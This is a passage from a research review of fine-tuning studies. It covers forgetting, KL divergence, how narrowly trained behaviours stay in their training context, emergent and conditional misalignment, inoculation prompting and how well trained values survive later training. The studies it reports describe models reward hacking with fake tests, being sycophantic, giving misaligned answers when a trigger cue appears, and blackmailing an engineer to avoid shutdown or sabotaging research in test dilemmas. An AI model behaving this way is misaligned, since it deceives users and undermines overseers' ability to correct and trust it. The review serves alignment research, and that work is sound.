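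There is little evidence from larger models. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned code models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on Python files that used only one style of indentation or string formatting, and the gap between suppression and erosion appeared only in some cases. In all of these experiments, the new data were also a narrower selection of the old. When the researchers instead replaced some grammar rules with new ones, the models first forgot and then slowly relearned, but the tests did not establish whether the old representations survived. Teaching a model to comply with harmful requests may be closer to replacing a rule than to deleting one.

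### Early drift in other models

Other studies confirm that the learning rate matters, but some also find that representations change much sooner. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters on conversations and compared them at equal training loss. As the √(aη) calculation predicts, higher learning rates rotated the main directions in the residual stream further from those of the original model and caused more forgetting. But much of the rotation happened in the first steps of fine-tuning, and the rest happened more gradually.

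Rofin and colleagues attribute this to large update steps rather than a slow random walk. Within a single update, the rotation grows roughly in proportion to the size of the step, while the improvement in training loss tails off, so large steps cause more rotation for the same improvement. If they are right, the steady part of the gradient can move old features too, at least when the model is trained to do something it didn't already do. In the grammar experiments, the new data were a subset of the old, so the steady part of the gradient may have done little to disturb the old representations.

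*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) supports the 1/η rule for behaviour but also suggests that noise isn't the only cause of forgetting. Marek, Cho and colleagues pretrained very small models on English and fine-tuned them on Spanish until they reached a fixed loss. At low learning rates, the number of steps needed was inversely proportional to the learning rate. Lower rates reduced the damage to English, but with diminishing returns, whereas damage from noise alone should have kept shrinking towards zero.

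Some overwriting may be unavoidable if a model has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues compared two models with 6 million parameters, one pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000. During fine-tuning, they penalised changes in each model's predictions on text it had generated. The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The heavily trained one could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other, apparently because it was already storing nearly as much as it could. In a separate test, they mixed text like the original training data into the fine-tuning batches, which let them train quickly at a high learning rate with little forgetting.

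### Reinforcement learning and KL divergence

The training method also affects how much a model forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, trying dozens of settings each for reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill and barely changed scores on six unrelated benchmarks. With supervised fine-tuning, the model reached similar scores on the new task but lost more of its old skills.

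The researchers attribute this to how far each method moves the model's answers. They measure the distance with KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions over the same set of answers:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) · log[p(y)/q(y)]

Here p(y) is the original model's probability of answer y and q(y) is the fine-tuned model's. The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical, and it grows quickly when the fine-tuned model rarely gives answers that the original model gave often. Swapping p and q usually gives a different number.

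In this invented example, answers A and B are both correct and C is wrong. Two fine-tuned models are both 98% accurate, but one is much further from the original model than the other.

| Answer | Original model | Trained on its own correct answers | Trained on outside examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 60% | 73.5% | 2% |
| B, correct | 20% | 24.5% | 96% |
| C, wrong | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| KL divergence from the original | 0 | 0.30 | 2.19 |

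On-policy training, which includes most reinforcement learning, uses answers the current model has just produced. It makes the correct ones more likely, roughly in proportion to how likely they already were. If A and B are both correct and A starts out three times as common as B, it stays about three times as common. Supervised examples come from elsewhere and may all give B, which can make the model give up A even though it could have become equally accurate without doing so. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that on-policy training finds the perfectly accurate solution closest to the original model, as measured by reverse KL divergence (with the fine-tuned model first).

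They tested the idea on a small image network that had learned to classify clothing and to label digits as odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so there were many equally accurate solutions. They then trained the network further on digits alone. KL divergence on the digits accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, compared with 34–58% for the size of the weight change, depending on the measure, and 52–55% for the change in activations. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

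The strongest evidence came from an experiment in which the researchers calculated the perfectly accurate set of digit labels closest to the network's original answers. Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning does not offer unique protection here. In a separate comparison on science questions, models trained on their own answers forgot less, whether or not the training also penalised wrong answers.

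Supervised fine-tuning also changed the language model's representations more than reinforcement learning did. On random Wikipedia paragraphs, their similarity to the original model's was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, although accuracy on the new task was similar. This measure compares which texts the model represents as alike. The lower value suggests that supervised training can reorganise representations within one or two passes through the data, well before we would expect the slow erosion seen in the grammar experiments, but it does not show that information has been lost.

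### Forgetting as a loss of weight

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar advantage for reinforcement learning in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters, on tests that included refusing harmful requests. Some reinforcement learning adds a penalty for moving away from the original model, but removing this penalty made little difference in most cases. Supervised training also caused much less forgetting when the researchers used the current model to generate fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data.

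To explain the result, Chen and colleagues simulated a model as a mixture of old and new behaviour, similar to the formula for the compartmentalized account. When a single component covered both, supervised training caused slightly less forgetting than reinforcement learning. With separate components, supervised training took probability away from the old one, while reinforcement learning moved the new one towards its target and left the old one largely unchanged.

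*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) calculates what happens when the training data contain only new behaviour. The best solution for supervised training then gives the component for the old behaviour a weight of exactly zero, which suppresses it completely even though the component itself is still correct. Reinforcement learning avoids this in the calculation partly because its target explicitly includes the old behaviour, which a real reward for the new task may not do.

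### Disputes over the explanation

Several studies from 2026 challenge the link between KL divergence and forgetting. In one, *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) identified the attention heads that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model used to answer chemistry questions. The model trained on science questions with reinforcement learning still used 72.5% of these heads, compared with 59.0% for the model trained with supervised learning. The reinforcement learning model also kept more of its earlier skills, even though its KL divergence from the original model was larger on tests of those skills. However, the researchers applied reinforcement learning to a model that had already had supervised training, so the two methods did not start from the same model.

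*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) reports two models whose outputs had moved almost equally far by another measure of distance, yet one kept 83% of its earlier performance and the other 95%. The experiment was small, but it makes it less likely that a simple law links distance to forgetting.

Whether a small distance prevents forgetting also depends on which tasks researchers measure it on. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that handle images and text on five recent tasks in sequence, including navigation, geometry and financial charts. Reinforcement learning caused substantial forgetting. They prove that a small KL divergence on the old tasks limits how much performance on them can fall, but that a small divergence on the new task gives no such guarantee unless the tasks are similar. Refusal and medical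 question answering, for example, involve very different prompts, so a model could stay close to its old answers on medical questions and still change how it responds to harmful requests.

Another explanation attributes forgetting to particular tokens in the training data. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that supervised data contain many tokens that contradict the model's confident predictions, while the model's own answers contain few. Leaving these tokens out of training nearly eliminated forgetting. This fits the KL explanation, because training a model against a confident prediction greatly changes its output distribution.

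The most practical objection is that earlier comparisons used poor settings for supervised training. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, choosing the learning rate and batch size based on the sum of the gain on the new task and the change in old skills. They compared ordinary supervised training with self-distillation, an on-policy method that trains the model on its own answers, guided by a copy of the model that is given the correct answer.

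| New task | Method | Gain on new task, points | Loss on old skills, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Supervised | 34.6 | 1.4 |
| Science | Self-distillation | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | Supervised | 28.5 | 2.7 |
| Tool use | Self-distillation | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam | Supervised | 23.3 | 9.9 |
| Bar exam | Self-distillation | 26.7 | 5.4 |

On science, choosing settings only for the new task would have raised supervised training's score on that task by another 2.2 points but lowered its score on old skills by 7.1 points. Joshi and colleagues also repeated an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which supervised training had caused severe forgetting. With different settings, supervised training matched reinforcement learning on the new task and lost essentially none of the old skills. On-policy training still worked across a wider range of learning rates and did clearly better on the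 bar exam.

In these experiments, most of the loss in old skills was on tests that required the model to write something, such as code, mathematical solutions or a response to a harmful request. Multiple-choice scores fell much less, which suggests that the models often kept the knowledge but became worse at producing a usable answer. The two kinds of test covered different skills, though, so the comparison is indirect.

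Severe forgetting also began early in training. Neither the distance the weights had moved nor the loss on the new task distinguished the runs that forgot from those that did not. A slow random walk can't easily explain forgetting this early. The cause could be suppression, or early damage from large updates of the kind Rofin and colleagues describe.

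## When does a new behaviour stay in the context where it was trained?

The compartmentalized account depends on a gate, g(x), that is high for inputs resembling the new training data and low for everything else. Fine-tuning data often don't determine which inputs the gate is high for. If every example has the same system prompt, a model can fit the data equally well by changing its behaviour everywhere or only under that prompt, and both outcomes occur. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 OpenAI report on a chatbot that was rewarded in training for using creature metaphors under a "nerdy" persona prompt. It began using them under other prompts too, and mentioned goblins in conversations where they didn't belong.

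### The Persona Hierarchy Model

Zhao and colleagues use the default persona, the character a model shows without a system prompt, to explain the difference. In their Persona Hierarchy Model, this persona influences behaviour under every prompt, and each system prompt adds its own local persona. If the training prompt evokes a persona close to the default, fine-tuning changes the default persona and the new behaviour spreads to other prompts. If it evokes a more distant persona, fine-tuning mostly changes the local persona and the behaviour stays in that context.

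Prompts have trouble overriding a model's default behaviour, whether the default is to accept or refuse harmful requests. Telling a Qwen3-4B model to refuse these requests only partly reversed its training to accept them. The original model accepted only 76.1% of them when a prompt told it to accept everything.

To measure how far a behaviour spreads, the researchers fine-tuned a model under one system prompt and tested it under that prompt and many others. They define narrowness as

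narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

Narrowness is the rate of a behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts, excluding prompts that explicitly ask for the behaviour. In one experiment, models trained to mention goblins did so in 63.8% of replies under the training prompt and 0.4% under other prompts, a narrowness of 63.4 percentage points. Models trained to be sycophantic agreed with wrong answers 67.1% of the time under the training prompt and 46.1% under other prompts, a narrowness of only 21 points.

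The main study covered 120 fine-tuned models, one for each combination of two base models, four behaviours and 15 training prompts. The behaviours were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, sycophancy and reward hacking, which here means writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. The prompts ranged from "You are a helpful assistant" to instructions to play an angel, an amnesiac or the echo of an extinct society.

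Before any fine-tuning, Zhao and colleagues ran 10,000 web texts through each model under each prompt and averaged the activations at the last input token to get a persona vector for the prompt. They then measured the cosine distance between this vector and the one for the default persona, averaged over a band of middle layers. The further a prompt's persona was from the default, the narrower the behaviour trained under it tended to be. The correlation, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Squaring these figures suggests that distance accounts for roughly half the variation in narrowness in Qwen and a third in Llama. The correlation was stronger for some behaviours than for others, so the researchers use distance to rank training prompts rather than to forecast how far a behaviour will spread.

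### Where the gate seems to sit

Activation patching gives some idea of how the model confines a behaviour. Zhao and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned model's residual stream at one layer with the stream from the model before fine-tuning. They did this either at the tokens of the system prompt and the header that opens the user's turn, or at the tokens of the header that opens the assistant's turn. The system prompt differs between contexts, while the assistant header is always the same.

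In models that mentioned goblins only under their training prompt, patching the system-prompt positions greatly reduced these mentions, while patching the assistant header did little. The effects were reversed in the model trained under "You are a helpful assistant", which mentioned goblins everywhere. Reward hacking depended more on the assistant header in most models, but its dependence on the system prompt increased as the behaviour became narrower.

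This is consistent with narrow behaviours depending on a signal computed from the system prompt, and broad ones on a state the model enters before every reply. However, patching one layer usually removed only part of the behaviour. In a model trained to hack under the helpful-assistant prompt, patching the assistant header at layer 16 lowered the hacking rate from 72% to 46%.

### Changing the distance

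A correlation between distance and narrowness could arise because unusual prompts differ from ordinary ones in some other way, so Zhao and colleagues tried to change the distance. In one experiment, they trained a model first with no system prompt and then again under a specific persona prompt. When both stages taught the same behaviour, its final narrowness was below 7 points in every case. The table shows the average rate of each behaviour under prompts other than the second-stage one.

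| Behaviour | First stage only | Second stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning goblins | 46.4% | 0.4% | 68.0% |
| Sycophancy | 52.3% | 46.1% | 70.8% |
| Reward hacking | 64.5% | 27.0% | 71.0% |

Some of this is unsurprising, because the first stage had already spread the behaviour. But the second stage alone kept goblins almost entirely within its own prompt, while the same training after the first stage raised the rate under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%. Earlier training on a different behaviour could also make a new behaviour less confined to its prompt. Training on goblins with no system prompt cut the narrowness of later sycophancy training from 20.7 to 7.4 points and moved the persona vectors of the later prompts closer to the default.

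A second experiment changed the distance without teaching any of the four behaviours. It trained the model, under a persona prompt, to respond to 8,000 web texts as it would with no system prompt. Behaviours later trained under that persona prompt spread further in all nine combinations of prompt and behaviour the researchers tested. With a "playful mentor" prompt, the narrowness of reward hacking fell from 18.5 points to about zero.

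Distance can't be the whole explanation, though. The same procedure cut the playful mentor's distance from the default by 94%, but the narrowness of goblin mentions fell only from 61.9 to 51.3 points. A vocabulary quirk may stay tied to a playful prompt for reasons that this measure of distance doesn't capture.

### Training a gate on purpose

If a behaviour spreads because the default persona changes, protecting that persona should confine the behaviour to the training context. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty to fine-tuning that applies only when the model has no system prompt. The penalty is the KL divergence between the original and current models' answers, so the model can change under the training prompt but is penalised for changing its default behaviour.

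After ordinary fine-tuning on reward hacking under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B hacked in 69.0% of solutions under that prompt and 69.5% under others. With the penalty, it hacked in 74.2% of solutions under the training prompt but only 10.7% under others, so the penalty also reduced hacking under many prompts it had never covered. Mixing the original model's default replies into the training data worked about as well.

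Even an arbitrary cue doesn't by itself confine a new behaviour to prompts that contain it. After fine-tuning on risky financial advice with a meaningless session number as the system prompt, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave misaligned answers to 57.1% of general questions when the number was present and 48.8% under other prompts. With the penalty, the rates were 68.8% and 3.3%.

They also tried the penalty in reinforcement learning on programming problems, with a flawed grader that accepted any solution that came with its own fake test function. The accuracies in the table are averages over four system prompts, one of which prohibited reward hacking.

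| Training method | Average accuracy | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 44.0% | 42–55% |
| With a KL penalty under the training prompt | 40.3% | 0% |
| With a prompt that invites hacking during training | 39.1% | 23–45% |
| With a KL penalty under the default prompt | 44.2% | at most 0.2% |

A standard KL penalty also stopped the hacking, but it removed most of the accuracy gain. Accuracy varied by several points between runs, so the accuracy comparison is less certain than the fall in hacking. The new penalty also eliminated hacking under the training prompt itself, so it did more than confine the behaviour to that prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model tried the exploit too rarely for reinforcement learning to reward it.

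Contrasting data can make a behaviour depend on context without any penalty. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to answer requests for a bird species with names from an 1838 book that are no longer used. Every request came from a user called Michael. On general questions from Michael, the model adopted a nineteenth-century persona 8.1% of the time. When the researchers added requests from other users, answered with current bird names, the rate rose to 71.9% for Michael but stayed low for everyone else.

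In a simplified version of their explanation, the trait has strength a + b, where a comes from the task and b from the name. When the task and the name always occur together, training only fixes the total, a + b = 1. If a makes up most of that total, the trait hardly appears on questions unrelated to birds. The new examples include the task without the name or the trait, so a must be 0 and b must be 1. The name then brings out the trait on any subject. This kind of conditional behaviour forms because the data include examples both with and without the trait. Mixing in a model's default replies provides the same contrast.

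### Emergent misalignment and attempts to remove it

Sometimes the earlier behaviour is the bad one, and developers try to train it away. The main test case is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 by fine-tuning models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Models trained on the same insecure code showed little of this broad misalignment on standard tests when the users in the training data asked for the code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. The apparent intent behind the code so far seems to matter more than the code itself.

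Emergent misalignment depended partly on context from the start. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers to 20% of ordinary questions, and to 65% when the prompts evoked a coding task. They tested whether three common remedies remove the misalignment in both cases. The two simple remedies are mixing good examples into the bad data and training on good examples afterwards.

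The third, inoculation prompting, adds a system prompt during training that asks for the bad behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Developers then leave the prompt out when they use the model. The idea is that if the prompt already makes the bad replies likely, training has less reason to change the model's character. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses this as a difference in log-probabilities. Let q be the probability that the training data give to a reply, and p the original model's probability for it under a given prompt. The amount left for training to explain is proportional to

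log(q / p)

As an invented example, suppose q is 90%, and p is 1% under a neutral prompt and 50% under the inoculation prompt. Then ln(q/p) is 4.5 under the neutral prompt and 0.6 under the inoculation prompt, so the inoculation prompt removes most of the pressure on the model to change.

But the model could also learn to behave badly when that prompt is present. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work by Riché and Warncke that attributes part of the benefit to training under a fixed prompt, whatever its content. The Persona Hierarchy Model also supports this explanation, because a malicious assistant is presumably far from the default persona, so behaviour learned under such a prompt should stay in that context.

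### Conditional misalignment

Dubiński and colleagues found that all three remedies greatly reduced misalignment on standard tests, but that some of it returned when the prompts resembled the training data. They call this conditional misalignment. For example, to make a prompt resemble the insecure code used in training, they asked the model to answer a general question inside a Python string.

| Training | Model | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
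|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chats | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4o | not reported | 0.3–0.4% |

The cue that triggers the behaviour can also be a topic. After training on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes containing a poisonous ingredient, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a prompt from a user bored on a road trip was changed to mention a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

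When a cue was present, the misalignment was as broad as before and included harmful advice, extreme views and deception on subjects unrelated to the training data. Dubiński and colleagues therefore divide the effect of fine-tuning into an unconditional part, which the remedies mostly remove, and a conditional part, which may remain. In the compartmentalized account's formula, the remedies lower g on ordinary prompts but not on prompts that resemble the bad data.

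However, the evidence is uneven. After 10,000 good examples, the remaining rate was only 0.41% and came from two of the eight test questions, so later training seems to have removed nearly all of the conditional behaviour too. Dubiński and colleagues cite a stronger case from MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, whose models had become misaligned after learning to reward hack during reinforcement learning. Safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the misalignment remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

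Inoculation leaves a particularly obvious cue, because the inoculation prompt itself can bring the behaviour back. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to answer personal questions as Hitler would have, but only when the user requested a distinctive reply format. When asked for its name in that format, it claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculation with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost eliminated this claim in most runs, but using that prompt at test time raised the rate to nearly 100%. With a different inoculation prompt, the persona disappeared in every run and returned only under prompts very close to the one used in training.

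How developers produce the training data also affects how far a behaviour spreads. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers under an inoculation prompt. When later given that prompt, the model gave misaligned replies to 21.6% of unrelated questions if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 3.1% when the training data included the reasoning behind the wrong answers and 6.3% when the researchers removed it. These differences may help explain why inoculation worked better for MacDiarmid and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning with reasoning throughout and reported a 75–90% reduction in misalignment.

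In the 2024 sleeper agents study, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to behave maliciously only when a trigger was present. The behaviour persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Conditional misalignment resembles these earlier backdoors, but it forms without anyone choosing a trigger.

### Which prompts bring the behaviour back

It is hard to tell from a prompt's wording whether it will trigger a trained behaviour. After inoculation with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", some of Dubiński and colleagues' models also claimed to be Hitler when the prompt was "When roleplaying, be funny!" or even "Never adopt any unexpected characters". With the "be funny" prompt, the rate of such claims was 0% in some training runs and 90% in others.

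In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) looked for a better predictor in the model's activations. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on five kinds of bad advice, using the malicious-assistant prompt as inoculation. The smaller models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt.

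The researchers recorded the model's activations just before it replied to each of a range of test prompts. They measured how similar these activations were to the average activations on the inoculated training examples, and compared this measure with a standard measure of similarity between the texts of the prompts. The table shows the rank correlation between each measure and how strongly the prompts brought back the behaviour.

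| Behaviour and model | Similarity of activations | Similarity of text |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14 billion | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Writing in capitals, 7 billion | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Writing in capitals, 14 billion | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Kwon and colleagues chose the layer where the correlation was highest, which may make it look stronger than it is. Some test prompts also asked directly for bad advice, so they could have raised misalignment without reactivating anything learned in training. But the results for capital letters are hard to explain by wording, and they suggest that g(x) depends on how the model represents a prompt. No one has yet tested this by changing the activations and checking whether the behaviour returns.

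Attempts to restrict a behaviour more precisely to its intended prompt have had mixed results. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) replaces the ordinary inoculation prompt with prompts containing an invented token, which should have no connection to anything else. Prompts that negated the instruction or replaced the token with English synonyms still often brought back misalignment, though its strength varied widely between runs. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds clean examples under neutral, unrelated and negated prompts to teach the model which prompts should not trigger the behaviour.

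Such contrast may tie a behaviour more closely to its training context but also strengthen it there. When Clarke and colleagues combined inoculated examples of reward hacking with clean examples under an ordinary assistant prompt, misalignment rose from 6.7% to 15.7% under the inoculation prompt and didn't change under the ordinary prompt.

### Leaks between contexts

Even when a behaviour appears only in the context where it was trained, fine-tuning may leave traces in the model's activations on unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*) studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, including false facts about baking and risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first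 five tokens. When they converted these averages into words, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning subject. Adding the averaged difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary questions also made it produce text like the fine-tuning data.

The researchers gave this information to an AI agent, which identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of the models after at most five exchanges with them. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it in 39% of them, even with 50 exchanges. In an online discussion of the work, Minder and colleagues described the shift as "mostly context-independent".

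If the new behaviour were tightly confined to its training context, this shift would not appear on unrelated text. To test whether the shift affects the model's predictions, Minder and colleagues replaced the activations along its direction with those of the original model. This made three fine-tuned models worse at predicting the fine-tuning texts, so the shift had helped them there. Two of the three became better at predicting unrelated text, which suggests that the shift had slightly impaired their predictions there. The third had changed so much in fine-tuning that the test was inconclusive.

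The shift seems to come from uniform data. If every example is about baking, a model can lower its training loss by representing baking all the time. Adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning texts reduced the traces considerably, and with equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer identify the subject reliably. Fine-tuning a general model for chat left little or no trace. Many experiments on the two accounts use narrow datasets, so they may show more leakage than a developer's broader training would cause.

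Behaviour can also spread beyond the context where it was trained even when the training data is harmless. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on advice that was appropriate in its own context and tested them where the same advice would be wrong. In one dataset, the advice was to keep or share research data, and the test questions were about private data, such as mobile app users' data. Another dataset was about selecting farm animals by sex, and the test questions were about treating men and women equally.

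After training on 1,000 examples, misaligned answers rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2% on privacy and from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1% on gender equality. The models still mostly behaved well on other subjects, so the new behaviour was limited to some subjects, though not the set a person would have chosen.

Bakman and colleagues attribute this to similar internal representations. A simple case shows the logic. If fine-tuning adds a rank-1 update uvᵀ to a weight matrix, an input with representation h has its output shifted by

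u(v · h)

The shift is large when a question's representation h lies along the direction v and zero when h is perpendicular to it, so v acts as a soft gate. Questions with similar representations therefore receive similar shifts, even if their right answers are opposite. In the experiments, the representations of test and training questions were almost as similar to each other as those of two training questions, partly because the researchers had written both sets to share a structure.

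Two experiments then tested this explanation. The first measured the average change that fine-tuning had caused in the model's representations of the training questions. Adding this change to the original model's representations of the test questions produced misaligned answers. The second experiment subtracted the average representation of the test questions during fine-tuning. This made later misalignment much rarer in most cases, but the models also learned the training data somewhat less well.

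The earlier good behaviour was still available. Showing the privacy-trained models a few good answers to similar questions in the prompt nearly eliminated the problem, with no further training. General safety data did little to prevent it, even at four times the size of the training set, but 50 good examples about privacy returned results on that test to their original level. The models apparently had not learned to distinguish the two contexts, and examples from the second context enabled them to do so.

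### Reuse of an existing persona

Emergent misalignment also raises the question of where the conditional behaviour comes from. A model trained on insecure code can behave badly on topics such as dictators and medicine, which the training data doesn't cover, so that behaviour must have another source. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for one in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any bad fine-tuning.

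The method gives the model the same reply twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Since only the description changes, the difference in activations reflects how the model represents the speaker. Nadaf repeated this in four domains and extracted a four-dimensional subspace from each. On a scale where 1 means identical, the subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on average, while random ones would overlap by less than 0.001. The model therefore represented reckless speakers in a similar way across the four domains.

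Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing this subspace from its activations at every step:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuning with the persona subspace blocked | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning with a random subspace blocked | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, persona subspace added to activations | up to 45.4% |

Emergent misalignment thus seems to need a representation that the model already has, and strengthening that representation is enough to produce it. This agrees with OpenAI's finding that a feature for morally dubious characters controlled misalignment in GPT-4o. It also fits the finding that misaligned models can be repaired by replacing their activations with those of a clean model. In such cases, fine-tuning seems to add little that is new and instead makes the model use an existing character more often. This would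 explain why narrow training has such broad effects and why the well-behaved character could survive alongside the misaligned one.

The blocked model also failed to learn the narrow bad advice in its training data, so the block may have removed its ability to portray any bad character, not just its tendency to become one. The random subspace had the same number of dimensions but may have carried much less of the model's activity, which makes it a weak control. Nadaf studied only one model, which had already been through alignment training, so the blocked subspace could come from pretraining or from alignment.

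Timing also made a large difference. When Nadaf blocked the subspace only after the bad fine-tuning, while the model was writing its answers, misalignment fell by just 36%. The trained model may have other ways of expressing the behaviour by then, or blocking may work less well at that stage. Preventing weight changes along the same subspace during training had almost no effect, with 26.6% of answers still misaligned. The new behaviour depended on a representation the model already had, but the weight changes that brought it into use were outside that subspace.

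## How well do trained values and character survive later training?

Refusal is a fairly narrow trait that concerns one kind of request and is usually easy to detect from a single reply. Values such as honesty or concern for animals, and the character they belong to, affect answers on many subjects and what a model does when it works on its own with tools, so they may depend on more of the network. That could make them more durable, because later training on one subject would leave most of what they depend on unchanged, or more fragile, because more kinds of training would disturb some part of it. Most studies of values measure behaviour rather than activations, so they are better evidence of how much of a value survives than of what remains in the network after the value disappears from behaviour.

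### Telling a value from a habit

A model can pass a test of a value by learning a habit that happens to fit the test. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) uses a formatting rule to show how narrow such habits can be. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on mathematics solutions that put the final answer in a box. On other subjects, such as gift advice, the model boxed only 10.3% of its answers. When each training solution also began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, the rate on other subjects was 94.5%. The sentence's meaning can't fully explain this result, because a neutral remark that the question came from a larger set of problems also raised the rate, to 62.5%. The researchers don't know why.

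A value should affect only the answers where it is relevant, unlike a habit that appears everywhere. In another experiment, de la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3.5-4B on everyday advice that gave weight to animal suffering. On 200 new prompts, the model showed more concern for animals than before, but it answered coding and science questions normally. The effect was weaker when the training answers made the same practical recommendations but gave mostly practical reasons for them.

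Researchers can also ask a model for its reasons. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught models the same rules with different justifications, and the models later explained their choices with the justification they had learned. But a model can also learn to recite a reason. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. The models gave different answers when asked what "Claude" believes and what they themselves believe, so a model can apparently know what a character values without fully adopting that character.

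### How widely alignment training carries over

To tell whether a value survives later training, we first need to know in which situations the model had it. Kutasov and colleagues studied this by fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measuring how often it misbehaved in three fictional dilemmas. In each one, the model acts on its own and can do something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

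| Training data | Size, tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with fuller ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Similar dilemmas, with fuller ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice data, the user faces the difficult decision and the model only advises, whereas in the tests the model itself has to act. Yet this small dataset worked as well as one 28 times larger that closely resembled the tests, and the resulting model also did better on a broader automated audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Before training, Claude revised each answer to fit the constitution more closely, and without this step the misalignment rate was 19%.

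Training on cases like the test was less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such cases. The blackmail score alone would have overstated how well Sonnet 4.5 had learned the value.

Claude Sonnet 4 was considerably more likely to sabotage research in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation well enough, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in stories. On the compartmentalized account, the model's aligned character depended partly on the name Claude.

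Lindsey (2026), from the same company, is less optimistic, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general remark in a statement of research priorities, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. But it fits many of Kutasov and colleagues' results, since their first datasets worked badly and most of the improvement came from changing how they wrote the answers. Carefully chosen data can produce wide transfer, but a developer shouldn't expect it by default.

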